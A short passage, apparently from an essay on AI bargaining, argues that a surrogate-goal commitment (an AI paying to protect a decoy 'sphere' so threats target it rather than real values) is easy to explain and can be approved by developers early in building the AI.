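Unlike most of the commitments in dispute, this one is easy to explain beforehand. People can understand that the AI will sometimes pay to save the sphere so that nobody takes hostages, and they can choose the decoy and limit the payments. The AI may not need a new value. According to the Center's agenda, it only has to treat threats to the decoy as it would have treated the original threats, and developers could approve that as a policy for one kind of negotiation. If surrogate goals work only when an agent adopts them before its other bargaining commitments, as Oesterheld suggests, the time to ask for approval is while people are still building the AI and can easily say no.
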